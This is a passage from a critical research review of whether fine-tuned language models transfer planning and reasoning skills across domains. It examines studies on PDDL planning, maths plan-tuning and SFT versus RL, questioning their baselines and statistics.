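| Ferry | 99% | 96% | 95% | 92% |
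| Floor-tile | 100% | 93% | 73% | 80% |
| Blocksworld | 90% | 100% | 4% | 92% |
| Child-snack | 91% | 90% | 95% | 88% |
| Spanner | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Satellite | 16% | 13% | 16% | 34% |
| Maintenance | 98% | 0% | 99% | 98% |
| Parking | 56% | 45% | 62% | 14% |
| Transport | 84% | 86% | 88% | 91% |
| Miconic | 95% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Average | 82.9% | 71.4% | 72.2% | 78.1% |

Renaming and the compact format each lowered the average by about 11 points without changing what the plans meant. Belcamino and colleagues conclude that the model's ability is closely tied to the surface form of the text. The scores for individual domains support a weaker conclusion, because most of each drop comes from a single domain, which differs between the two tests. Without Maintenance, renaming lowers the average only from 81.2% to 79.3%, and without Blocksworld, the compact format lowers it only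 from 82.1% to 79.8%.

The collapse in Blocksworld may have little to do with the format. The standard model solved 96% of Blocksworld problems after the first pass through the data, 50% after the second and 90% after the third. The format stayed the same throughout these swings, so the final score could be low just because training ended during a similar dip. The checker-reward model wrote plans in the same compact format and solved 92%. Each version was trained only once, so nobody knows how often such a collapse would recur.

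The renaming run also had a different training schedule. The standard model made three passes through the data, while the renaming model made one pass through three copies of it. During that pass, the chance that an example had codes instead of names rose steadily from 0 to 100%, so about half of the examples kept their ordinary names. The stretch in which nearly every example had codes came at the end, when the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, was lowest.

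As Belcamino and colleagues acknowledge, renaming both removed the everyday meaning of the names and stopped any name from meaning the same thing in two problems. Either change could have caused the failure on Maintenance.

A larger difficulty is that the researchers retrained the model for each format. A low score after retraining may mean that the format is harder to learn from, so we cannot infer from it what the standard model relied on. High scores are ambiguous too. Renaming a Ferry problem does not change how many actions it has or how many arguments each action takes. A model that has practised on renamed problems could recognise Ferry from these counts and apply habits that work only in Ferry. This would explain both the 96% on renamed Ferry problems and the zero on Rover.

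The checker-reward run is more informative about transfer because any working plan earned full reward, so matching the reference plans brought no extra benefit. Half a pass of RL raised the model's average from 51.9% to 80.1%, but it still failed every problem in the new domains. Rewarding success instead of imitation was therefore not enough to produce transfer. However, all of the reward came from the ten training domains, and the run started from a model already trained by imitation.

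The zero result is better supported than the explanation for it, but it applies to one small model that was trained on plans without reasoning. Belcamino and colleagues suggest that a model might need to be larger or train on many more domains to learn a general procedure.

### Renaming without retraining

Renaming the symbols only at test time is a better way to find out what a trained model relies on. PlanBench, a widely used set of planning tests, includes Mystery Blocksworld for this purpose. It has the same rules as Blocksworld, but unrelated words replace the names of the actions and properties. Any valid plan for one version is valid for the other once the names are translated.

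Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5-72B, with no further fine-tuning, the same 40 Blocksworld problems at five levels of renaming. As the share of meaningless names rose from none to all, the model solved 27 (67.5%), 25, 19, 15 and 16 (40%) of the problems. The shortest solution to each problem stayed the same length, so the renaming did not make the problems harder for a conventional planner.

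With 40 problems, the 95% intervals for the two ends of the scale (52% to 80% and 26% to 55%) overlap slightly. A problem-by-problem comparison would be more precise. The overall fall is more convincing than the small differences between neighbouring levels.

The model evidently used the names, but it may still have had a planning strategy. A model can work backwards from the goal correctly and still lose track of what a meaningless word stands for, as a person might when playing chess with renamed pieces. The errors support this distinction, since strange names and a strange domain seem to cause different failures. Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole decline to malformed and illegal actions, whereas Belcamino's model mostly chose legal actions that did not lead to the goal.

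Success on renamed problems also doesn't show transfer to a new domain, because the structure is still that of Blocksworld and a model could recognise it. The test can show whether a gain from fine-tuning depends on familiar names, but this requires scoring both the base model and the fine-tuned model on both the original and the renamed problems. If fine-tuning raises the original score by 60 points and the renamed score by 5, most of the gain depends on the names. Belcamino's renamed version doesn't provide this comparison, because codes were used in training as well as in the test.

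### New maps and longer routes

A learned procedure can transfer well when the rules of the task stay the same. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to find shortest routes on grid maps with some connections blocked. In pre-training, the models saw random walks on all the maps, including those reserved for testing, so they could learn which points were neighbours. Fine-tuning then taught them shortest routes on a single map of 2,000 points. Given a start and an end point, the models wrote the route as compass directions, without any reasoning.

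The models found a shortest route more than 90% of the time on other maps, which differed in size and in how many connections were blocked. These maps had no points in common with the training map, so the models could not have copied whole routes from fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to step to a neighbouring point in the direction of the destination, a procedure that does not refer to any particular map.

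This result is compatible with Belcamino's zero because the test tasks here were much closer to the training tasks. The four possible moves and the type of goal never changed, and pre-training had covered the layout of the test maps. Rover and Briefcase, by contrast, required the model to use actions it first encountered in the prompt.

The route-finding models did fail more often when routes were longer than any in fine-tuning, solving 77.4% of routes with 21 to 30 steps and 53.0% of those with 31 to 40. One possible reason is that a longer route gives a model more chances to make a mistake. To test this, Tong and colleagues split each long route into two parts, both within the training range, and gave the models each part separately.

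For the longest routes, the models solved both parts 79.6% of the time. When they could solve both parts, they solved the whole route only 58.9% of the time. They also solved the whole route but failed at least one part in 6.1% of cases. Together these figures give the overall success rate:

0.796 × 0.589 + 0.061 = 0.530

On the shorter group of routes, the models solved both parts 84.6% of the time, and in those cases they solved the whole route 81.1% of the time. The parts therefore became only a little harder as the routes grew, but the models' success on whole routes whose parts they could solve fell by 22 points. The models had a procedure that worked on new maps but became unreliable when applied many times in a row.

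Adding routes of 32 or 34 steps, about 1% of the training data, raised success on 30-step routes to nearly 90%. Routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little even when they made up 12% of the data, and 80-step routes made the results worse. Reinforcement learning never beat the best model from supervised fine-tuning. Choosing the shortest of ten attempts raised the scores, but they still fell steeply as routes got longer.

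*In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also found that route-planning models did worse on maps with longer solutions, although training them to write out their reasoning helped considerably. A model may therefore fail a transfer test because plans in the target domain are longer than those in the source, even though its strategy applies. Researchers can control for this by matching plan lengths or reporting scores separately for each length.

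The choice of training problems also mattered. With the number of examples fixed, training on one route for each of many pairs of points led to 94% success on new maps, compared with 82% for training on 32 different routes for each of fewer pairs. Including more of the map's points also helped, and when too many were missing, adding more pairs of the remaining points could not make up for them.

A small follow-up with maths problems gave a similar result. On one category of problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 70% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples raised this to 82% when the examples covered many combinations of operations, but only to 74% when they covered fewer combinations with more problems for each. By analogy, a planning model might learn more from a few problems in each of 400 domains than from 4,000 in each of ten. The analogy is loose because a new combination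 of operations is a much smaller change than a new set of actions.

### Reported gains across domains

Several papers report that fine-tuned planners do generalise across domains. How much they add depends on what the models had already practised.

Training and test problems are most alike in *SafeGen-LLM*, a paper on robot safety by Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026). They added safety rules, such as a ban on placing anything on top of a fragile block, to four planning domains. After SFT and then RL with rewards based on VAL's reports, Qwen3-14B solved 88–100% of new problems in each domain, compared with 0–2% for the base model.

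Fan and colleagues call this cross-domain generalisation, but the model had trained on all four domains, so the gains are in-domain. Some of the improvement also came from learning the format. Before training, the checker could not read 90% of Qwen's Blocksworld plans, or any of the Spanner plans from a second model, Llama-8B.

Fan and colleagues' test of input formats is more relevant to surface imitation. The Qwen model, trained only on problems written in PDDL, solved 95.5% of the test problems in that form. Without retraining, it solved 92.5% when the same information was given in JSON, a common data format, and 84.0% when it was given in plain English. Unlike Belcamino and colleagues, Fan and colleagues changed the notation after training, and the model kept most of its ability. However, the domains were still familiar, and the model was about eight times the size of Belcamino's.

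*Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains with a method called PDDL-Instruct. The model first learns from explanations of why each step in a plan is valid or invalid. It then writes its own plans, stating what is true before and after every action. A checker called VAL checks each step, and the model trains on its feedback for up to 15 rounds. The final model works without VAL.

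On tests of 100 problems each, Llama-3-8B's success rate rose from 28% to 94% on Blocksworld, from 1% to 64% on Mystery Blocksworld and from 11% to 79% on Logistics, in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. Detailed comments on errors worked better than a simple verdict of valid or invalid, which led to success rates of 89%, 49% and 72% respectively.

The paper describes the test domains as unseen but never lists the training domains. All of its sample training prompts come from Blocksworld, so the 94% on Blocksworld is probably an in-domain result. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure but uses different names. The gain there was 63 points, nearly as large as the 66 points on ordinary Blocksworld. If the model was not trained on Mystery Blocksworld, this would be good evidence that the improvement did not depend on familiar names.

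Of the three domains, only Logistics could show transfer to a new kind of task. Its rise from 11% to 79% would be the strongest cross-domain result in this group of studies if all the training problems were about blocks, but would show no transfer if they included Logistics. The published details do not establish which is the case. At least one of the explanations used in training was also unsound, since it recommends stacking A on B and then picking up B, which VAL would reject because A is on top of B.

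*Plan2Evolve* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of transfer, because its training and test tasks are known to differ. The base model writes planning domains in PDDL, and a conventional planner solves problems in them. The base model then explains in ordinary language why each action in a solution is possible, what it changes and why some alternatives would not work. Fine-tuning the same model on the results avoids bringing in knowledge from a stronger teacher model.

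All 5,807 training examples came from versions of Blocksworld. The tests included three tasks absent from training, with 200 problems each: setting up a laboratory experiment, tidying a room and assembling machine parts. The results for Qwen3-4B include a control trained on the plans and the states they pass through, without the explanations.

| Model | Laboratory | Room | Machine parts |
|---|---|---|---|
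| Base model | 24% | 12% | 34% |
| Trained on plans and states only | 16% | 14% | 50% |
| Trained on plans with explanations | 42% | 17% | 49% |

The gains of 18 points in the laboratory and 15 points with machine parts are too large to be explained by the choice of 200 test problems. The 5-point gain in the room is less certain. The larger Qwen3-8B gained only 8, 3 and 3 points, and each of its scores has a standard error of about 3 points.

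Huang and colleagues conclude that the explanations are crucial. Training without them lowered the score in the laboratory domain. In the machine-parts domain, the model did just as well without them, so something simpler may have transferred there, such as familiarity with the notation or with typical sequences of actions. Longer answers do not explain the overall gain, because the model trained with explanations wrote about 15% less than the base model.

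In another experiment, a stronger model, Qwen3-30B, wrote the explanations. The 8-billion-parameter student then scored 57%, 44% and 63% on the three tasks. A student trained on the stronger model's own solutions, the usual form of distillation, scored 47%, 19% and 40%. A better teacher therefore doesn't fully explain the first student's results. The planner may explain the difference, because it guaranteed that every plan in the training data worked.

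The new tasks were still fairly close to the training tasks. They involved more than 300 unfamiliar objects, new surroundings and new goals, but the actions were similar to those for moving blocks. The shift was more like going from moving blocks to moving containers in a port than to delivering parcels.

Huang's models also started with more ability than Belcamino's. Before fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model already solved between 12% and 34% of the problems in the three new tasks, while Qwen3-1.7B, the model Belcamino and colleagues used, scored 0% on all three. Fine-tuning may have made the larger model use an existing ability more reliably. The two studies differ in model size, in their use of written reasoning and in how far the test domains were from the training domains, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. Testing Huang's block-trained models on Rover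 and Briefcase would at least show whether their gains carry over to a new set of actions.

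## Do plans learned from one set of maths problems help on another?

A plan for a maths problem is usually a few lines of ordinary language, such as "find the total cost, then the new value, then subtract". No program can check it step by step, as VAL checks formal plans, so researchers judge it mainly by whether it leads to the right answer. The evidence so far points to small gains at best when plans learned from one set of problems are used on another, although such plans seem more portable than lists of block moves because the same advice could suit a school exercise and an olympiad question. The best-known larger gain is mostly due to comparing with a model that ordinary fine-tuning had made worse.

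### Learning plans from a larger model

*PLAN-TUNING* (Parmar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and Arizona State University, trained small models to imitate a larger model's plans. In one example, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%, and the task is to find his profit. The plan is to calculate the total cost, the increase in value, the new value and then the profit. Carrying it out gives a cost of $130,000, an increase of $120,000, a new value of $200,000 and a profit of $70,000.

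Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote five plans for each training problem. It also listed conditions a good plan should meet and scored each plan against them on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers kept plans that scored at least 80, had a language model carry them out, and threw away those that led to a wrong answer. This left 6,586 training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 10,000 from MATH, a harder set from school competitions.

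The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B on each dataset separately and used the plans in two ways. In the first, the model learned to write the plan, the worked solution and the answer. In the second, it learned to write only the plan, and the base model, with no further training, carried it out. The baseline was ordinary SFT on reasoning and answers without a separate plan.

Each model was then tested on its own dataset's test set (1,319 problems for GSM8K, 500 for MATH) and on two harder sets, OlympiadBench (674 olympiad problems) and a set of 933 AIME problems. The AIME set is labelled "AIME 2024", but that year's papers contain only 30 problems, so most of the set must come from earlier years. Many of those problems were probably in the base models' pre-training data, and some may also be in MATH, which draws on the same competition.

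| Model and training set | Training responses | Own dataset | OlympiadBench | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GSM8K | Ordinary | 81.4% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| | Plan and solution | 86.2% | 32.2% | 32.3% |
| | Plan only | 86.4% | 34.3% | 34.0% |
| Gemma, MATH | Ordinary | 65.4% | 22.1% | 14.0% |
| | Plan and solution | 74.2% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| | Plan only | 83.8% | 31.8% | 29.4% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Ordinary | 80.7% | 28.8% | 29.1% |
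| | Plan and solution | 87.1% | 30.3% | 32.1% |
| | Plan only | 85.7% | 30.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen, MATH | Ordinary | 53.2% | 12.0% | 5.6% |
| | Plan and solution | 73.8% | 23.4% | 19.1% |
| | Plan only | 79.4% | 31.0% | 31.5% |

Parmar and colleagues conclude that plans teach a model to break problems down, and that this matters most on unfamiliar, difficult problems. The table partly supports this, since both kinds of plan training beat ordinary SFT on every test, for both models and both training sets. Someone who has to fine-tune one of these models on MATH would do much better with plans than with the ordinary responses.

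### A baseline that got worse

The most striking gains are on AIME after training on MATH. Gemma scored 29.4% with plan-only training, about twice the 14.0% it scored with ordinary training. But ordinary training on GSM8K, which has much easier problems, gave 28.6% without plans. With 933 test problems, the standard error of each score is about 1.5 points, so 29.4% and 28.6% are statistically indistinguishable.

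The same thing happened with Qwen. It scored 31.5% on AIME after plan-only training on MATH, 29.1% after ordinary training on GSM8K and 5.6% after ordinary training on MATH. On OlympiadBench, ordinary training on GSM8K came within about 2 points of plan-only training on MATH for both models.

Grade-school problems are unlikely to have taught the models olympiad maths. A simpler explanation is that both models could already solve about 30% of the AIME problems, and that ordinary training on GSM8K did little harm while ordinary training on MATH did a lot. If so, much of the apparent gain from plans comes from avoiding the harm that ordinary training does.

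The size of the gains fits this explanation. Averaged over both models and both kinds of plan training, the gain over the ordinary baseline on AIME was 15 points when the training problems came from MATH, but less than 4 when they came from GSM8K. On OlympiadBench, the gains were 11 points and less than 2. If plans taught a general way of solving hard problems, it is unclear why they would help so much more where the baseline had collapsed. The smaller GSM8K gains are better evidence of transfer, although only Gemma's 5-point plan-only gain on AIME clearly exceeds the sampling error.

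*PLAN-TUNING* has no row of base-model scores, so it doesn't show how much damage there was. The developers' own reports give a rough substitute. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for the same version of Gemma, and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives one score for Qwen3-8B with its long "thinking" mode switched off.

| Model and test | Base model, as published | Ordinary | Plan and solution | Plan only |
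|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B on GSM8K | 94.4% | 81.4% | 86.2% | 86.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B on MATH | 83.8% | 65.4% | 74.2% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-8B on MATH | 87.4% | 53.2% | 73.8% | 79.4% |

None of the fine-tuned models beat its base model's published score, even on problems from the dataset it was trained on. Prompts and marking differ between laboratories, so a difference of a few points would mean little, but the deficits of 18 and 34 points after ordinary training on MATH are harder to dismiss.

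A small RL experiment points the same way. Parmar and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B on GSM8K with rewards for correct answers, and it scored 19.9% on GSM8K. Another copy, also rewarded for plans that resembled Gemini's, scored 28.4%, and a version trained by SFT scored 5.2%. Google DeepMind reports 62.8% for a model of the same size before any of this training, so the small size that Parmar and colleagues blame for the low scores cannot be the main reason. Something in the training or the marking must account for most of the shortfall.

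It is unclear what went wrong with ordinary training. The paper describes the baseline's responses only as conventional reasoning with an answer. If these were the brief solutions supplied with the datasets, the models may have learned to write less. They may also have picked up an answer format that failed the exact-match marking. Or they may have got stuck repeating themselves, since the paper's conclusion says that plan training reduced a "token-repetition issue". All of these would affect how the models write rather than how well they plan.

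They would also give the plan-trained models an advantage unrelated to plans. Those models were trained on new text that capable language models wrote and that was checked for correct answers, while the baseline may not have been. A fairer baseline would be trained on solutions written by the same language models and filtered in the same way, with only the plans removed.

### The missing cells

The most direct test of whether plans transfer between sets of maths problems would be to train on GSM8K plans and test on MATH, and vice versa. *PLAN-TUNING* reports neither result. It tests each model only on the test set of its own training dataset and on two benchmarks that no model had trained on.

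The discussion of the results obscures this gap. It describes Gemma's ordinary baseline as trained on GSM8K and scoring 81.4% on GSM8K and 65.4% on MATH, and treats the difference as a sign that small models generalise poorly. In the results table, the 65.4% belongs to a different model, trained on MATH. The difference therefore shows that MATH is harder, or that training on it did more damage.

The passage on out-of-domain tests again mixes results from different models. It gives the Gemma baseline's scores as 31.5% on OlympiadBench and 14.0% on AIME, but the first comes from the model trained on GSM8K and the second from the one trained on MATH. The GSM8K-trained baseline scored 28.6% on AIME. If the passage had used the GSM8K-trained models throughout, the AIME improvement from plan-only training would have been from 28.6% to 34.0%, rather than from 14.0% to 29.4%.

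Parmar and colleagues also trained Gemma on GSM8K and MATH together. Its GSM8K score fell by about 2 points, and its MATH score improved only when it learned plans and solutions together, from 74.2% to 75.6%. They attribute the decline to differences between the datasets in problem structure and reasoning style, which they think stop a model from forming one coherent way of planning. They suggest that the MATH score rose because the extra GSM8K examples taught the model the output format.

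If they are right, the result suggests that the model did not learn a general planning strategy. A model that had learned to break down any maths problem should gain from a second set of examples, or at least do no worse. But the evidence is weak, because a 2-point difference between two scores on 1,319 problems is about one and a half standard errors if the scores are treated as independent, and the paper describes no repeated runs. The mixed training may also have carried over some of the damage that came with MATH.

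### Handing a plan to another model

Plan-only training can help researchers tell whether a wrong answer comes from a bad plan or from a mistake in carrying out a good one, though the paper doesn't pursue this use. An ordinary score doesn't distinguish the two. If one model writes the plan and another follows it, researchers can change either model while keeping the other fixed.

Results in *PLAN-TUNING* suggest that training on MATH mostly damaged the model's ability to carry out plans, rather than its ability to write them. After this training, Gemma scored 74.2% on MATH when it wrote both the plan and the solution, but 83.8% when the base model carried out the plan. On AIME, the scores were 20.0% and 29.4% respectively. Training on GSM8K had done little harm, and having the base model carry out the plan changed scores by at most 2 points on any test. The comparison isn't perfect, because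 the model that wrote only plans was trained differently from the one that wrote plans and solutions.

The handover also makes the comparison of the two training sets cleaner, because the same base model carries out both sets of plans. These are the AIME scores, along with two controls the study would have needed.

| Who wrote the plan | Who solved the problem | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Base model | Not reported | Not reported |
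| Base model | Base model | Not reported | Not reported |
| Model trained on GSM8K plans | Base model | 34.0% | 31.9% |
| Model trained on MATH plans | Base model | 29.4% | 31.5% |

Plans from the model trained on grade-school problems were at least as useful as plans from the model trained on competition problems. Both models may have learned the same general way of planning, which would be good news for transfer, or the plans may have made little difference and the base model solved the problems by itself. The first row would help distinguish these explanations by showing the base model's score without a plan. A score of 20% would mean the plans helped a great deal, while 32% would mean they hardly helped at all. The second row would show whether the base model needed any training to write plans that good.

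*Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) uses one of these controls. The solver is LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in many parts of a text over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. The plans come from several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B and LLaDA itself. Having LLaDA write its own plan shows how much planning adds without outside help. No planner receives the correct answer, and each plan is limited to 100 tokens by default. Such a limit is useful in any handover test because a long plan can contain most of the solution, leaving the solver only to copy it.

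Earlier work gives some reason to expect planning to transfer better than execution. In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained small models to imitate a larger one at either breaking a problem into parts or solving it. Skill at breaking problems down carried over to other tasks, datasets and solver models, while skill at solving them was harder to pass on and generalised poorly. The researchers suggest this is because solving takes a lot of subject knowledge, whereas breaking problems down takes only general strategies.

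Handing a complete plan to a solver can also make the planner look worse than it is. Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, argue that fixed plans are brittle because the solver may make a mistake or find something the plan did not account for. In their system, the planner chooses only the next step, the solver carries it out, and a third model summarises the result before the planner chooses again. The planner is a small set of additional weights attached to the solver and is trained separately. Researchers could therefore test transfer by training planners on different datasets and attaching each to the same solver, without needing a complete plan in advance.

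### Plans compared with solutions

Before *PLAN-TUNING*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued in *CPL* (Critical Plan Step Learning) that plans should transfer better than solutions. Their reason was that formulas and code are tied to one kind of task, while plans capture more abstract choices, such as which knowledge to apply. They started from DeepSeekMath-7B-Base and used the questions and final answers from GSM8K and MATH, but not the human solutions.

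The method searches over plans. The model proposes several first steps, then several ways to continue from each, until it reaches full solutions. A step gets a high value if the solutions that follow from it tend to be correct. The model first trains on successful attempts, then on pairs of alternative steps, where it learns to favour the step with the higher value. Pairs whose values differ most get extra weight.

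The final model's score rose from 35.2% to 41.6% on MATH and from 63.2% to 73.8% on GSM8K. It also improved by between 2 and 12 points on all five tests outside maths. Unlike *PLAN-TUNING*, this study reports the base model's scores throughout, so these are gains over the base model. But every model was trained on both maths datasets, so the results don't show whether learning plans from one helps on the other.

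The study's direct comparison of plans with solutions gives weaker evidence. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on its own correct solutions and another on its own correct responses in plan form, then tested both on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 6,511 difficult reasoning problems. The base model scored 58.8%, the solution-trained model 58.9% and the plan-trained model 59.5%. The 0.6-point gap between the two trained models is about the size of one score's standard error, though Wang and colleagues treat the result as support for plans.

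Their other experiments also support the idea. Adding more pairs of plan steps improved results both on MATH and on tests outside it, while adding more pairs of solution steps made them worse. The training method mattered as well as the content. When the researchers used the same first-round search data without weighting it by value, the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, dropped from 28.8% to about 25%. With the weighting, it rose to 31.3%. The team published the work again in November 2025 as *Teaching LLMs to Plan, Not Just Solve*, with the same main gains.

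### From GSM8K to MATH

In *iCLP*, Chen and Niu (2025) include one of the experimental conditions missing from *PLAN-TUNING*. They suspected that plans written in words transfer badly because the words are tied to particular problems. Their method uses a language model to summarise each step of a worked solution as a short plan, then converts the plan into six codes from a set of 2,048. Similar plans should receive similar codes, whatever their wording. The fine-tuned model writes these codes before each step, then writes the step itself in ordinary language.

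Chen and Niu trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K and tested them on MATH-500. They also trained versions that used plans in words and versions that used RL but no plans.

| Model size | Base model | Plans in words | Plans in codes | RL without plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 15.8% | 15.8% | 20.8% | 17.9% |
| 3 billion | 39.6% | 39.8% | 44.2% | 40.4% |
| 7 billion | 42.4% | 43.8% | 46.2% | 45.6% |

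Plans written in words, as in *PLAN-TUNING*, added between 0 and 1.4 points, while plans written as code added between 3.8 and 5.0. With 500 problems, none of the gains from coded plans is convincing alone, but they are more credible because all three model sizes improved by a similar amount. For the largest model, coded plans did about as well as RL without plans, so the gain may not depend on planning.

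With coded plans, training on MATH itself raised the largest model's MATH-500 score by 26 points, to 68.6%. Training on GSM8K produced about 15% of that gain. It did not improve scores on the 30 AIME problems from 2024 for any model size or method. The study reports no results for transfer from MATH to GSM8K, so it cannot show whether transfer is stronger in one direction.

Chen and Niu also merged the plans from both datasets, which they present as a way to accumulate planning knowledge, and report that all three models improved on the base model. The largest model gained more than 20 points on MATH and 10 on AIME, but it had gained 24.5 and 16.7 from training on MATH alone. The improvement over the base model therefore doesn't show that adding a second dataset helped, and it doesn't clearly contradict the decline that Parmar and colleagues found.

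Even the gains on the full MATH test should be treated with some caution. For all three model sizes, Chen and Niu's base scores on MATH and GSM8K match the figures in Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report*, so they may come from Alibaba's tests, with different prompts from those given to the fine-tuned models. The base scores on MATH-500 are not among those figures, so the small gains on MATH-500 after fine-tuning on GSM8K are the more trustworthy part of the study.

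## When does training on one subject improve reasoning in others?

Fine-tuning a model only on maths problems can raise its scores in science and programming by more than 15 points. In early 2025, tests on a card game started a debate about whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can achieve this or whether it takes reinforcement learning. The evidence now indicates that skills learned through SFT can transfer if the base model is capable, the examples contain long reasoning and training continues for long enough.

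### A card game with new rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it with a rule changed in each. One task was a card game in which the model combines the values of four cards to make 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always stated the rule. Given a 4, a 5, a 7 and a king, (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 is correct under the training rule. When the king is worth 13, the model needs another solution, such as (13 − 5) × (7 − 4).

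In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It gave its moves as compass directions in training and as turns, such as "left" or "slightly right", in the test.

| Test with the changed rule | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text (correct steps) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
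| Navigation, images (correct steps) | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Every score rose with RL and fell with SFT. But the RL models had already been through SFT, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilise the format of the models' answers. The experiment therefore shows what RL adds after SFT, not that RL could have replaced it.

A score of 1.3% on navigation is too low to come from poor navigation alone. A model that kept writing "north" when the prompt asked for "left" would score close to zero however well it understood the route. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested for this kind of mistake with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They built "fake" tests in which the prompt stated a new rule but the program marked answers by the old one. For example, the prompt told the model to write 1 for "up",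 while the program accepted only "up". In Sokoban, the SFT models did about as well on the fake test as on ordinary problems, which shows that they could still solve the puzzle but ignored the new instructions.

To fix this, Lin and colleagues replaced the names of the four moves in each Sokoban training example with random words, which they explained in the prompt. Success with unfamiliar names rose markedly, and success on the fake test collapsed. This is limited transfer, since only the names of the moves changed. Belcamino's planning model was also trained on renamed actions but still failed in new domains.

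On harder puzzles, with larger grids or a second box, models trained on worked reasoning did much better than models trained only on the correct moves, which did badly. SFT with both varied prompts and worked reasoning matched or beat RL on these tasks. The reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained by RL on the same tasks, so RL had helped produce the SFT training data.

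### What RL restored

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tracked the card-game scores throughout training. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.) Under the changed rule, the Llama model's accuracy peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 and then declined, even as its accuracy under the training rule kept rising. RL recovered part of the loss, but accuracy never exceeded its earlier peak. RL helped only when it started between about checkpoints 420 and 1,200. Jin and colleagues suggest that RL needs both successes and failures to learn from, and that the model succeeded too rarely before this range and varied its answers too little after it.

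They also suggest that SFT does damage here because the same four cards often have several solutions. SFT raises the probability of only the solution in the training example and lowers that of the others, whereas RL rewards any formula that works.

These results suggest that RL restores lost ability more than it creates new ability. However, the comparison with SFT's peak favors SFT, because it selects the checkpoint by its score on the target. The loss on ordinary problems kept falling after the peak and so didn't reveal the decline, which is why Jin and colleagues value RL as an automatic safeguard against it.

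The card game is also an unusually hard test of transfer, because every training example in which a king counts as 10 strengthens a habit that leads to wrong answers on the test. Maths training doesn't contradict the rules of chemistry in this way, so results from the card game may be weak evidence about transfer between subjects.

### From maths to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that developers had trained to reason. They used four tests of maths, four of other reasoning and four of what they call non-reasoning tasks, such as following instructions. To compare the models, they defined the Transferability Index (TI). For each group of tests, one first calculates the average relative gain:

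ΔR = average of (fine-tuned score − base score) / base score

The index then divides the gain elsewhere by the gain in maths:

TI = 100 × ΔR(other tests) / ΔR(maths)

A positive index means that scores outside maths rose as well. Models trained by RL consistently had higher indices than those trained by SFT, and many of the SFT models had negative indices on the non-reasoning tasks.

These models differed in much more than their training method, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems. The SFT model learned from correct reasoning traces generated by the larger Qwen3-32B, while the RL model received only a reward for correct answers.

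| Test | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (reasoning about plans) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting false information) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

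This is better evidence for RL than the card game, because RL improved results in several real subjects while SFT lowered many of them.

The index is a poor guide to these results because ACPBench dominates it. The base score on that test is so low that the SFT model's rise counts as a relative gain of 541%, compared with 31% for science. Applied to the published scores, the formula gives about 86 for SFT and 84 for RL on the other reasoning tests, although the paper reports 68.6 and 79.6. Without ACPBench, the indices would be about zero for SFT and 15 for RL, so SFT would no longer appear to transfer.

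A small in-domain gain also inflates the index, as it does other transfer ratios. Another SFT model, trained on Qwen3-32B's responses without long reasoning, gained less than 5 points in maths. Its index of 742 was by far the highest of the three models, but its average score on the other reasoning tests was slightly below that of the SFT model with long reasoning.

The rise on ACPBench, a planning benchmark, is hard to interpret. Training on maths raised the score by 55 to 59 points whichever method the researchers used. The SFT model without long reasoning did best, at 69.3%, so long reasoning was evidently not necessary. The score may have risen simply because the base model often failed to give its answer in a form the marking program could read.

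Huan and colleagues attribute SFT's losses to how far it moved the model from its starting point. The RL model's token probabilities stayed closer to the base model's, which supports this explanation. Their measure of change in the model's internal activations is weaker evidence, because on non-reasoning tasks it was nearly the same for SFT (38.2) and RL (36.9), although the two models' average scores on those tasks were 21.1% and 53.2%.

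### Scores that fall before they rise

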